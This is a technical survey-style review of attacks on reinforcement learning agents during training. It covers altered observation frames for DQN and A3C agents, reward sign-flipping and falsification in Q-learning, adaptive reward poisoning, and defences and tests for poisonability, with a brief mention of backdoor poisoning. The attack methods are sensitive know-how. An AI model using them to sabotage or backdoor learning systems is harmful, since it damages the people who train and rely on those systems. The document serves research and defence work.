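Behzadan and Munir add in their 2018 survey that the agent reached an always-losing policy in about as many steps as normal training takes to reach its best performance. The agent therefore seems to have converged to a bad policy rather than failed to converge. The attacker chose that policy, but only for its low score, so the experiment fits the broader definition of denial of service.

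The experiment has a serious weakness because the agent earned its low scores while playing on altered frames. Even a good policy would lose if it kept receiving misleading frames, so we can't tell from the scores whether the attack damaged what the agent had learned.

### Altering only some of the frames

An attacker may not be able to alter every frame. Kos and Song tried three ways of doing less work against an agent trained with A3C, a policy gradient method that also estimates the value of each state. Altering every tenth frame had little effect. Calculating an alteration every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as calculating a new one for each frame. The third attack altered a frame only when the agent's value estimate was above a threshold, meaning that the agent was close to scoring. This did far more damage than altering every tenth frame, with a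 similar number of alterations per game (about 120, compared with 125).

Behzadan and Munir's survey lists these as attacks on training, but Kos and Song attacked an agent that had already finished training. Their results show that the timing of an attack greatly affects how an agent plays, but they don't show how timing affects learning.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) then tested partial attacks on agents that were still learning. They trained DQNs on Breakout and Pong and altered each observation with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0. The attacker used untargeted FGSM with a limit of 0.004, about one grey level out of 256 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. This attacker knew the network's weights at every step, so it did not need a replica.

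In both games, agents attacked at rates of 0.2 and 0.4 got steadily worse, then recovered towards their best performance. Agents attacked at rates of 0.8 and 1.0 did not recover during the experiments.

Behzadan and Munir also tested the trained policies on unaltered frames, which the first Pong experiment had not done. The agents trained at the two lower rates played almost as well as an agent that had never been attacked. Those trained at rates of 0.8 and 1.0 played very badly even on unaltered frames, so the attack had damaged the policy itself.

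### The turning point and the replay memory

Behzadan and Munir explain the turning point by the contents of the replay memory. When the attack begins, the memory holds only clean records, so the first altered ones rarely appear in a training batch. The agent can adapt only once the memory holds enough altered records for the batches to represent them properly.

If the attacker alters a share p of the observations, the altered share of a memory of M records is about p × n/M after n steps, until n reaches M and the share settles at p. With M = 50,000 and p = 0.4, the altered share is 20% after 25,000 steps and 40% after 50,000.

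This account explains why recovery is slow to start, but not why it fails at high attack rates. By this account, the agent should adapt soonest when every frame is altered, because its memory then fills with altered records fastest. The agent probably also needs enough successful play to learn from. At a rate of 0.4, most of its moves still follow its own best estimates. At 1.0, if the alterations always work, it follows its best estimate only by accident, and its memory fills with records of lost points.

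Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, repeated the experiment on CartPole, a small task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earned 1 point per step, up to 500. They used the same four attack rates, and again the agent recovered quickly at 0.2 and 0.4 but did not recover within the run at 0.8 or 1.0.

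At the two higher rates, performance peaked briefly before it fell. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the peak to clean records left in the memory. The effect disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began, the time needed to overwrite the memory's 50,000 records. The clean records therefore seem to have sustained performance temporarily, and a larger memory might have delayed the collapse without preventing it.

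They also derived a recovery threshold. Altered records bias the agent's corrections, and this bias shrinks only if the chance of drawing a clean record keeps rising during training. For an untargeted attacker and an agent that draws its records uniformly, they reduced this condition to p < 0.5.

There are good reasons to doubt that figure:

- The memory was completely clean when the attack started, so the clean share fell from 1 towards 1 − p at every attack rate. It never rose, even in the runs that recovered.
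- The experiments included no rate between 0.4 and 0.8, so they would fit a threshold anywhere in that range.
- The settings listed for the CartPole agent include prioritised replay, which favours records with large errors and so breaks the assumption of uniform drawing.

It is also unclear what a clean majority would mean, because each record contains two observations, the state before the action and the state after it. If the attacker picks observations independently and the agent stores what it sees, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the records are wholly clean at a rate of 0.4, yet the agents recovered. The evidence supports some threshold in these set-ups, but placing it at one half is only a guess.

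### Two ways of exploring

The Breakout and Pong experiments also compared two exploration methods. Epsilon-greedy, the usual method, makes an occasional random move. NoisyNet adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how much noise to use. At the two lower attack rates, the epsilon-greedy agents lost less performance before the turning point, while the NoisyNet agents reached it sooner. The epsilon-greedy agents also did better when Behzadan and Munir later attacked the finished policies at every frame.

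A year later, Behzadan and Munir (2018) got a different result from the comparison in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*. They used FGSM with a limit of 1/255 on three Atari games: Enduro, Assault and one that the paper calls "Blackout", presumably Breakout. In the training-time attacks, the attacker had no access to the victim's weights and worked from a replica. The ordinary DQN got worse in all three games. NoisyNet held up much better, and the attack hardly affected it in Assault.

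The difference in attackers could explain the training results. An alteration calculated on a replica must also work on the victim, and random noise in the victim's weights makes that less likely. The noise gives less protection against an attacker who can read the weights. But the 2018 study found NoisyNet more resistant after training even when the attacker knew the weights, which contradicts the 2017 result. The 2018 study trained only two models of each kind per game, so neither method has a clear advantage.

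### Unlearning or never learning

All the attacks on Breakout, Pong and CartPole at rates from 0.2 to 1.0 started when the agent was at or near its best performance. The attacks on training in the 2018 study also began only once the estimates were converging. These experiments therefore measured how an agent loses a skill and whether it regains it. An agent that starts with random weights has no examples of good play in its memory, so the recovery seen at rates of 0.2 and 0.4 may not occur when an attack begins at the first step.

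The first Pong experiment comes closer to that case, because the attacker acted while the agent was training. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the attacked agent's average reward diverged from the normal curve after 12 epochs (blocks of training), which suggests the attack began early. But the attack was targeted, tested on one game, and scored on altered frames.

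The length of the runs matters just as much, because the agents that did not recover may only have needed more time. Kos and Song resumed training a trained Pong agent with every frame altered by FGSM, at limits of 0.001 and 0.005, and it reached good performance again. Their agent used A3C and smaller images, so this doesn't refute the DQN results, but it shows that an agent can recover even when every frame is altered.

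There may also be no good policy to recover to. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with three states and two actions in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. With accurate observations, the best policy has a value of 100. Under attack, its value falls to 0 because the attacker can always trigger the wrong action. A policy that acts at random has a value of 50 with or without the attack. A learner could therefore find the best policy available under attack and still get only half the normal score. This attacker has far more power than one limited to a change of one grey level, but the example shows that a low score under attack doesn't prove that learning has failed.

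### Attacks from the first step

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest demonstration of an attack from the start of training, even though its attacker is surprisingly weak. The attacker can only append a few extra numbers to each observation. The agent still sees the true state and receives the true rewards. The appended numbers depend only on the state, and the rule that produces them stays fixed throughout training.

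The attacker finds a harmful rule by training many other agents from scratch under slightly different rules, moving towards the rules that gave the lowest average reward, and repeating. For CartPole, the attacker trained more than 8 million agents in two hours on four graphics processors. The victims used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In CartPole, two other simple control tasks and a small version of Breakout, new victims earned far less during training than agents that received random messages or zeros.

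Lu and colleagues prove that the attack cannot affect a learner that keeps its policy or estimates in a table, provided the starting values don't depend on the message. Each state always arrives with the same message, so the attacker only changes which row of the table the agent uses for that state. The damage must therefore come from the neural network. In CartPole, the researchers split the agent's experience into ten stretches, from the start of an episode to the end, and calculated the weight changes each stretch would produce. Under attack, the changes from early stretches worked against those from late ones.

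They also prove that a learner guaranteed to reach the best policy still reaches it under this attack, though perhaps much later. PPO with a neural network has no such guarantee. The attacker's goal was a low average reward over the whole run. Either a long delay or a permanent plateau would achieve this, and the experiments don't show which occurred.

### Larger agents

Later researchers often altered observations during training for the opposite purpose, hoping to make the agent more robust. This method is called adversarial training, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes the 2017 studies as examples of it. Failures of adversarial training provide evidence about denial of service.

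Zhang and colleagues got very poor results when they trained PPO agents to control simulated walking and hopping robots using altered observations. The alterations changed each measurement by at most 0.05 or 0.075 on a normalised scale. Training ran for 2 million steps, or 10 million for the humanoid robot. The table gives the trained agents' average scores with unaltered observations.

| Robot | No attack in training | Half the training steps attacked | Every training step attacked |
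|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

The agents were attacked at every step, so they had no clean period in which to learn a skill and then lose it. These results are therefore much closer to a failure from the start. The agents did not find good policies, even though such policies existed. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on honest observations, with a penalty for changing their actions when the observation changed slightly, and one of these humanoid agents still scored 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks.

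DQNs were more resistant. With half of the frames altered by up to 1/255, the average score on clean frames fell from 21 to 10 in Pong and from 34 to 25 in Freeway, another Atari game. One half falls between the rates tested in the earlier experiments, and it produced partial learning instead of a sharp switch between recovery and collapse. When every step was attacked, DDPG, a method for continuous control that also uses a replay memory, fell from 3,302 to 973 on Hopper but still balanced a pendulum perfectly.

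Attacks on policies after training had suggested a different ranking. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), policies trained with A3C and TRPO, both policy gradient methods, seemed more resistant than DQN policies. The tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an algorithm that produces resistant policies may still be vulnerable during training.

Much of the more recent work on poisoning these agents aims instead to plant a backdoor without disturbing training. *SleeperNets* (2024), which attacks PPO agents on Breakout and other tasks, counts an attack as stealthy only if the victim's training curve matches that of an unpoisoned agent. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested backdoors on a real wheeled robot and found that sparse poisoning left the robot's normal navigation intact.

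## False rewards fed to Q-learning agents

An attacker who alters an agent's rewards changes the standard by which it judges every move, and the agent has no other standard to check the rewards against. This differs from altering the agent's observations, which hides the right move from it.

In 2018 Han and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on the same task in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*. Their agents defended a network of 32 machines whose connections a central program could change. An intruder started with three of the machines and spread towards a critical server. At each step the agent received 80 zeros and ones, one for each machine (compromised or not) and one for each of the 48 links (on or off). It had 68 possible actions, such as isolating and patching a machine, reconnecting one, moving the server or doing nothing. The reward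 depended on whether the server was safe, how many machines could still reach it, how many the intruder held, and the penalty for the agent's action.

Han and colleagues trained an A3C agent and a double DQN, a variant that uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. With no attack on training, the double DQN kept 21 machines safe and connected to the server, and the A3C agent kept 20.

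### Flipping the signs of rewards

The first attack worked on the batches that the double DQN drew from its replay memory. The loss for each record is the square of the error

e = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a′ is the best next action. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward is 2e, so a small change to r raises the loss if it has the same sign as e. The attacker therefore looked for records in which r and e had opposite signs, picked the one with the largest error, and flipped the sign of its reward. Suppose the reward is 0.5 and the error is −0.3. After the flip the reward is −0.5, the error is −1.3, and the loss rises from 0.09 to 1.69.

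The attacker could flip one to five rewards per batch, and at most 5% of the rewards across all the agent's experiences. The agent's loss rose, as the attacker intended, but the agent still learned the best actions. Han and colleagues concluded that the attack only delayed learning, although the delay could be significant.

The result depends partly on how this attacker chose the flips. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a flip changes the reward by 2r. The exact increase in the loss is 4r(r − e), which is also positive when e has the same sign as r but is smaller in magnitude. With a reward of 0.5 and an error of 0.3, a flip would raise the loss from 0.09 to 0.49, but the attacker's rule does not select such records.

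A high loss is also a poor measure of harm. It means the estimates are far from their current targets, but the agent's behaviour depends only on which action has the highest estimate. An attacker who chose flips for their effect on that ranking might have done more damage with the same 5%.

### One false alarm and one missed compromise

The second attack falsified the state of the network. After each step, the attacker reported one healthy machine as compromised and one compromised machine as healthy. The defender's detector already missed 10% of compromises, but it had never raised a false alarm.

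To choose the two machines, the attacker first found the action the agent currently rated highest in the true state. It then changed the report on each machine in turn, noted the new estimate for that action, and kept the false alarm and the missed compromise that lowered the estimate most. This takes 32 trials, far fewer than testing every pair. The reward in the agent's record changed too, presumably because it depended on the number of machines reported as compromised.

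The average number of machines saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for the double DQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. An attacker who can choose any machine needs control over many of them during training, so Han and colleagues also limited the choice to two machines for false alarms and two for missed compromises. The agents still saved fewer than half as many machines as without an attack. Attackers who couldn't read the agent's network and worked from a substitute did almost as well, even when the substitute used the other learning algorithm.

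The attack still worked when limited to the first three steps of each episode. This is probably because the trained double DQN contained the intruder by isolating just four machines, so those steps covered most of the important decisions.

In another version, the attacker knew the best sequence of actions in advance and lowered the agent's estimates for those actions. This did more damage, especially to the double DQN. Han and colleagues call it a targeted attack, but the attacker still aimed for general failure, because it only steered the agent away from the right action without choosing a replacement.

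The attacker who flipped rewards could alter one experience in twenty, whereas the unrestricted attacker who misreported machines altered every one, so these results don't show that false observations are more harmful than false rewards.

Han and colleagues tested a countermeasure they call adversarial training on the double DQN. Whenever the agent chose an action deliberately and received a positive reward, they raised the reward by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. They reasoned that the agent's preferred action is probably still right when an attack begins, so a small bonus should help the agent keep it. Training became much less vulnerable to the attack with limited choices. Without an attack, the bonus could slow learning but didn't prevent the agent from finding the best actions.

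The bonus strengthens whatever the agent has already learned, so it should help much less if the attack begins before the agent has learned anything useful. Han and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave the study of attackers who know about the defence to future work.

### Why a few flips only cause a delay

Rewards are often noisy even without an attacker, and Q-learning copes by averaging over many of them. If an attacker flips a share p of the rewards for an action that always pays r, the average recorded reward is

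(1 − p)r − pr = (1 − 2p)r

At p = 5%, the average reward is 0.9r. If the flips are spread evenly across all actions, every average reward and the value of every policy shrink by a tenth, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, doesn't change. The flips do slow learning, because each one pushes an estimate the wrong way and the agent needs more unaltered rewards to correct it.

Flipping the same 5% of rewards can have a much larger effect if the attacker concentrates on one action. Suppose that action accounts for 8% of the agent's experiences. The attacker can then flip five of every eight rewards for it, and its average reward falls to −0.25r. Han and colleagues' rule picks the records with the largest errors, regardless of action, so it probably spread the flips too widely to have this effect.

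In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) prove a general version of the averaging argument. In their model, each reward is false with probability ε and true otherwise. Q-learning with a suitably shrinking learning rate converges to the correct values for the average of the true and false rewards.

Their example shows how far off those values can be. In one state, going left gives a reward of d, going right gives −d, and what follows is equally good either way. With probability ε, the attacker instead reports −C for left and C for right. With d = 1 and ε = 1%, the average reward is 0.99 − 0.01C for left and −0.99 + 0.01C for right. The agent switches to the wrong action once C exceeds 99, and the error in its estimates grows without limit as C increases. If every reward has to lie between −1 and 1, the attacker can only move the averages to 0.98 and −0.98, and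 the agent still goes left.

Capping the size of rewards therefore protects strongly against rare, random falsification. A sign flip doesn't change a reward's size, so it stays within the cap, which limits the damage from flipping 5% of rewards. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the network experiment, where the agent used a neural network and the attacker chose which rewards to flip based on the agent's errors, but averaging is still the most likely reason the agent recovered.

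### Consistent false rewards

An attacker may instead falsify every reward according to a fixed rule. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, analyse attacks in which the false value depends only on the state and the action. They call these attacks stealthy because the agent always sees the same value for the same state and action, so it has no inconsistency to detect. An automatic checker that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer would produce similar errors without an attacker.

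When rewards are corrupted consistently, Q-learning still converges, but to values that are correct for the false rewards. Huang and Zhu note that whether an attacker wants convergence depends on the attacker's objective. The attacker they study wants it, because the goal is to make the agent learn a chosen policy. They also give an objective for an attacker who only wants the agent to perform badly, but they analyze the targeted case.

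They then calculate how large the falsification must be. Let d be the largest change the attacker makes to any immediate value, and D the largest resulting change in the agent's final estimates. An estimate consists of an immediate value plus γ times a later estimate, so D can be at most d + γD. This gives

D ≤ d / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.8, falsifying rewards by 1 can shift an estimate by at most 5. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker has to close the gap between their estimates. At best it can lower one and raise the other, so the maximum shift must be at least half the gap.

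Huang and Zhu apply this to an agent that controls a valve in a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels. The agent minimises costs, with γ = 0.8. When the reservoir is full, the correct estimates are −26.61 for opening the valve and 8.71 for keeping it shut, so the agent opens it. An attacker who wants the reservoir to overflow has to close this gap of 35.32. Half the gap multiplied by 1 − γ is 3.532, and if the attacker can't change any cost by more than 3.532, the agent will never learn to keep the valve shut when the reservoir is full.

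The guarantee is conservative for these costs and transitions. An attacker who can change all six costs needs changes of about 17.7, five times the guaranteed limit. An attacker who can falsify only the cost of keeping the valve shut when the reservoir is full would have to cut it by more than 35.3, from 30 to below −5.3.

The example also shows that falsifying costs at one level can cause damage at another. False costs at the medium level can make the agent open the valve at the lowest level, so the reservoir never refills. An investigator who checked only the costs at the lowest level would find nothing wrong.

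### A deduction that comes and goes

A fixed rule leads to a fixed answer, so an attacker who wants the agent's policy to keep changing has to vary the falsification over time. The simplest case is an agent that repeatedly chooses between action A, which pays 1.0, and action B, which pays 0.6. Nothing happens afterwards, so the Q-learning update is just

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

If an attacker always deducts 0.5 from A's reward, the agent's estimate for A converges to 0.5, so the agent settles on B and loses 0.4 in reward on every choice. The attack then takes very little effort to maintain, because the attacker only has to falsify a reward when the agent tries A again.

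Suppose the attacker deducts 0.6 from A's reward for 20 updates, stops for 20 updates, and repeats the cycle. The agent updates both estimates every time with η = 0.1. During the deduction, A's estimate moves towards 0.4, and afterwards it returns towards 1.0. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so about 12% of the distance is left after 20 updates. A's estimate eventually swings between about 0.47 and 0.93, while B's stays at 0.6.

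The preferred action therefore changes twice in every cycle. A's estimate falls below 0.6 at the tenth update with the deduction and rises back above 0.6 at the third update without the deduction. The agent prefers B for 13 of every 40 updates, so training that stops at an arbitrary moment has about a one in three chance of ending with the wrong policy.

The switching attack prevents convergence, but it reduces the agent's reward less than the constant deduction does. An agent that always takes its preferred action loses an average of 0.13 per choice, compared with 0.4. The difference would be smaller for an agent that updates only its estimate for the action it takes. Once such an agent prefers B, it tries A only at random, so A's estimate takes much longer to recover.

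A shrinking learning rate defeats this attack. If the agent uses η = 1/n at the nth update, its estimate is the plain average of all the rewards so far. If the attack starts with the deduction, A's estimate is 0.4 after 20 updates, 0.7 after 40, 0.6 after 60 and 0.64 after 100. From the 61st update on, the estimate stays above 0.6 and approaches 0.7, so the agent settles on A even though the attack never stops.

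But an attacker who can see the estimate can adjust the timing. Suppose A's estimate is 0.7 after 100 updates. The attacker deducts 0.6 for 200 updates, which lowers the average to 0.5, then stops for 200 updates, and the average returns to 0.7. The next two phases have to last 1,000 updates each, and the two after that 5,000 each. The agent changes its preference in every phase and never settles, although the changes become rarer.

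### Attackers who follow the learner's progress

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study attackers of this kind in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker sees the agent's whole table of estimates before altering each reward, and may add or subtract at most Δ. The attacker tries to make the agent hold a chosen policy for as many steps as possible, so this too is a targeted attack.

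The usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies when the false rewards depend on the agent's progress. Zhang and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, every estimate eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value, up to an arbitrarily small margin, though the estimates may keep changing forever within that range. Their proof compares the attacked learner with two hypothetical learners that go through the same experience, except that one always receives Δ too much reward and the other Δ too little. Both hypothetical learners converge, and the attacked learner's estimates always lie between theirs.

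The band gives thresholds for Δ, which Zhang and colleagues calculate for a chain of five squares. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, and reaching the right-hand end adds 1. The attacker wants the agent to move left, into the wall, whenever it stands on the leftmost square. The gap in a state is the difference between the correct values of the best action and an inferior one. With γ = 0.9, moving right from the leftmost square is worth 0.385 and moving left is worth 0.247, so the gap is 0.139.

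| Threshold | How to calculate it | Value in the chain | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state | 0.0069 | Below it, the agent eventually learns the best policy |
| Δ₂ | (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap between the best action and the attacker's choice | 0.0069 | Below it, the attacker can't enforce the chosen policy |
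| Δ₃ | (1 + γ)/2 × the same gap | 0.132 | Above it, a fixed falsification can enforce the chosen policy |
| Δ₄ | Found by simulation | 1 | Above it, a fast adaptive attack works |

Δ₁ is the most useful of these thresholds for denial of service because below it, the agent ends up with the best policy whatever the attacker's goal. The other thresholds concern a particular policy that the attacker wants. Between Δ₁ and Δ₂, when they differ, the attacker can't impose that policy, but the agent may not settle on the best one either.

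In the example with A and B, later rewards don't matter, so γ is effectively 0 and the first three thresholds are all 0.2. An attacker who can alter both rewards succeeds by taking slightly more than 0.2 from A and adding the same amount to B. When later rewards matter more, γ is higher and the thresholds differ more. The ratio of Δ₃ to Δ₂ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. For tasks with long-delayed consequences, a wide range of attack sizes is therefore proven neither harmless nor sufficient.

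An agent can also lose much more than a small gap suggests. On the leftmost square, a single wrong move lowers the return by only 0.139 if the agent acts correctly afterwards. An agent that keeps walking into the wall loses 0.1 at every step, which adds up to a return of −1 if it continues indefinitely.

### How adaptive attacks save time

A fixed falsification of the rewards works slowly because it depends on the agent's exploration. Zhang and colleagues show that the time the attack takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, since an agent that explores by occasional random moves may need that long to try every action in every state.

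The adaptive attack speeds this up by steering the agent to states the attacker chooses. Before each update, the attacker calculates what the new estimate would be without interference. It then adds just enough to the reward to give the desired action the highest estimate, or subtracts enough that an undesired action no longer has it. The attacker begins with the target state furthest from where episodes start, using false rewards to guide the agent there. Once it has set the agent's choice in that state, it moves on to the next without changing the choices it has already set.

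In the five-square chain, Zhang and colleagues counted the steps, out of 100,000, at which the agent's estimates still did not match the attacker's goal. A fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 took 9,430 steps on average. The adaptive attack with a limit of 1 took 30, and a version that they refined by reinforcement learning took 13. In chains of 3 to 12 squares, this count grew exponentially with the chain's length for the best fixed attack, but only in proportion to it for the adaptive attack.

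These speeds depend heavily on the agent's learning rate, which was 0.9 throughout the experiments. At that rate, a single false reward almost completely replaces the old estimate. To shift an estimate by a given amount, the attacker has to change the reward by that amount divided by the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the same shift would take a change nine times as large.

The adaptive attacks also lose their advantage when the limit on each reward is tight. At a limit of 0.1, they did no better than the fixed ones. Both kinds still succeeded, even though 0.1 is below Δ₃, the size above which an attack is guaranteed to work.

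Speed matters to a denial-of-service attacker because training ends at some point. A slow attack that would eventually impose a terrible policy may leave the agent with a good one if the owner stops training first.

### Filtering out false rewards

If false rewards are rare, the learner can try to discard them. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, developed a version of Q-learning that keeps the past rewards for each state and action and uses a protected average of them in place of the latest reward. It calculates this average as follows:

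1. Split the stored rewards into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find a low and a high cut-off.
3. Replace any reward in the second half that lies beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself, and take the average.
4. Reject the result if it falls outside a plausible range, which narrows as more data arrive.

The last step guards against the rare cases when the cut-offs fail. Their 2024 method assumed that the learner receives a fresh sample for every state and action at every step. The newer method also works for an agent that follows a single path through its environment and sees one state at a time.

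After T steps, the error in the estimates is at most on the order of 1/√T + √ε, where ε is the probability that a reward is false. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid an error on the order of √ε if the honest rewards may be noisy with occasional extreme values.

Suppose one action pays 10 in one step out of a hundred and 0 otherwise, for a true average of 0.1. Another action always pays 0, but an attacker replaces 1% of its rewards with 10. The two actions produce identical data, so no learner can tell whether the true average is 0.1 or 0. The difference between these averages, 0.1, is the square root of the 1% corruption rate.

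This defence does not help against the attacks on A and B because it requires fewer than half of the rewards to be false. The constant deduction falsifies all of A's rewards, and the switching attack falsifies exactly half. The guarantee also assumes that false rewards arrive at random, with the same probability at every step. An attacker breaks that assumption by concentrating false rewards on a single action, as when flipping 5% of all rewards corrupts five eighths of one action's rewards.

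### When cheap reward poisoning is impossible

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) prove in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that an attacker with no restrictions can make any chosen policy the best one by changing rewards alone. The proof applies to an agent that plans from a complete description of its environment, including the rewards the attacker edits, and maximises its average reward. To check that the edit works, the attacker only has to compare the chosen policy with those that differ from it in a single state. With 10 states and 3 actions, that means 20 comparisons instead of 59,048. Changing how the environment responds to actions is harder, and an attacker who can change only this may be unable to make some policies the best.

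The impossibility results all concern targeted attacks in which the attacker must keep rewards within a normal range and wants to intervene only rarely.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every recorded reward must lie between 0 and 1. Their attacker may falsify a reward only when the agent departs from the attacker's chosen policy, which limits the total amount of falsification. A successful attack makes the agent follow that policy in nearly every episode, so if the attacker had to alter those rewards too, the total would grow in proportion to the length of training.

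They use an environment with two states and two-step episodes to prove that such an attack can fail. In state 1, the agent earns a reward of 0.25 for staying and 1 for moving to state 2. In state 2, it earns 0.6 for staying and 1 for moving to state 1. The attacker wants the agent to stay in both states.

An agent that starts in state 1 and stays there collects 0.25 twice, or 0.5 in total. If it moves to state 2 instead, the attacker can reduce the reward for that move to 0, but the agent can then earn 0.6 by staying in state 2. The attacker can't change that reward because the chosen policy prescribes staying there. The agent therefore does better by moving, whatever the attacker does.

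The attack becomes possible again if either restriction on the attacker is removed. If rewards can be negative, the attacker records −0.2 for the move, which brings the total for moving down to 0.4. If the attacker can also override actions, it makes the agent stay whenever the agent tries to move, and records a reward of 0. Moving then never leads to state 2, so it looks worthless. Rangi and colleagues prove that both methods work against any learner that would approach the best policy at the usual rate without an attack. The total amount of falsification grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes require only about twice as much falsification.

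The attack in the two-state example fails to impose the attacker's chosen policy, but it would still lower the agent's return. If the attacker records 0 for every move, an agent that starts in state 1 learns to move once and then stay. Its true return is 1.6 instead of a possible 2, a loss of 20%. An agent that starts in state 2 learns to stay there and gets 1.2 instead of 2, a loss of 40%.

### A test for linear environments

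Rangi and colleagues show that some environments resist limited poisoning but don't explain how to recognise them. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, provide a test that identifies them among linear environments. In a linear environment, a list of numbers called features describes each combination of state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the probabilities of reaching the next states are also linear in them. An environment with a separate table entry for every state and action is a special case.

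The test looks for a set of false reward weights that meets these conditions:

- In every state that the chosen policy visits, the chosen action is better than every other action by at least some margin ε*.
- The rewards for the chosen actions in those states stay as they were, so that the attacker pays nothing when the agent complies.
- The weights stay within a fixed limit.

A standard optimisation program can find the largest possible margin. If that margin is positive, the attacker can impose the policy with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, the environment prevents such a limited attack from working on some ordinary learning algorithms, even though they have no special defence.

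Shared features are one source of this resistance. Suppose the attacker's chosen actions in two states have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. Since these rewards must not change, both weights are fixed. If another action in the first state has features (0.5, 0.5), its reward is fixed at 0.5, and the attacker can't lower it below the chosen action's 0.2. If each reward were a separate entry in a table, the attacker could lower that one entry.

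Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that their test includes the earlier results. For the two-state example, it gives a margin of −0.1 (0.5 − 0.6). For a table with a limit Δ on each falsification, the margin is 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which is positive when Δ exceeds Δ₃, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for fixed falsification.

The test considers only states that the chosen policy reaches, which can change its result. In the two-state example, suppose every episode starts in state 1. An agent that follows the attacker's policy then never sees state 2, so the attacker can reduce the 0.6 there to 0 and will rarely have to make that change. Moving is then no longer worthwhile, and the attack succeeds. Rangi and colleagues exclude this attack by requiring the attacker to leave the chosen action's reward unchanged in every state.

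Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car climbing a hill and a pendulum. The attacker wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill and the pendulum to stay at a right angle. None of these tasks is linear, so the researchers first trained a network to find features that made them approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust, and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

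| Task | Attack succeeded in versions classed as vulnerable | Attack failed in versions classed as robust |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Hill-climbing car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test was usually right, but the attacker still reached its goal in 7–12% of the versions classified as robust, which should worry a defender. The classification also applies to the learned features, not the task itself. Retraining the feature network can produce different features, so the same robot may be classified as vulnerable in one run and robust in the next.

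A robust result gives even less assurance against denial of service, because it rules out only one policy that an attacker might impose. An attacker who wants a useless agent would accept any policy with a low return. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to sets of policies that all visit the same states, but the defender has to test the policies in any other set one by one. The test also doesn't cover an attacker who just keeps the agent from settling on any policy.

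Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, found that most work on attacking reinforcement learners falsified feedback values, and that few studies looked at denial of service or jamming, where the attacker can block a signal or hold it back without forging it.

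## Attacks that touch only a small part of training

Attackers who chose which time steps to target have ruined policies by falsifying the rewards of 1% or 2% of them. Two other attacks interfered more often but did not target the moments when interference would change the agent's behaviour most. DQNs recovered when one attacker altered 20% or 40% of their frames, and flipping 5% of a network-defence agent's rewards only delayed its learning. Where several machines train one policy together, corrupting a single machine can be enough to ruin it.

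### Why the attacker can't plan ahead

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) studies an attacker who can interfere with only some of a policy gradient learner's updates. The attacker sees each batch of experience before the agent learns from it and can alter the states, actions or rewards.

This attacker can't test changes to later data, as someone poisoning a fixed dataset could, because the agent hasn't collected that data yet. The attacker must also consider how an action affects later rewards. In one example, an action gives a smaller reward than its alternative at first but eventually leads to a state with a much higher reward. An attacker who looks only at immediate rewards would push the agent towards that action and so help it. Planning ahead would avoid this mistake, but the attacker would need to know how the environment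 responds to actions. Many earlier attacks depended on the attacker already having this knowledge. Sun and colleagues point out that in a setting such as market trading, getting it by experiment could be far too expensive, so their attacker learns only from the agent's experience.

They also argue that lowering an agent's return is usually harder than teaching it a given policy. The attacker first has to find behaviour that earns a very low return, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and then lead the agent to it.

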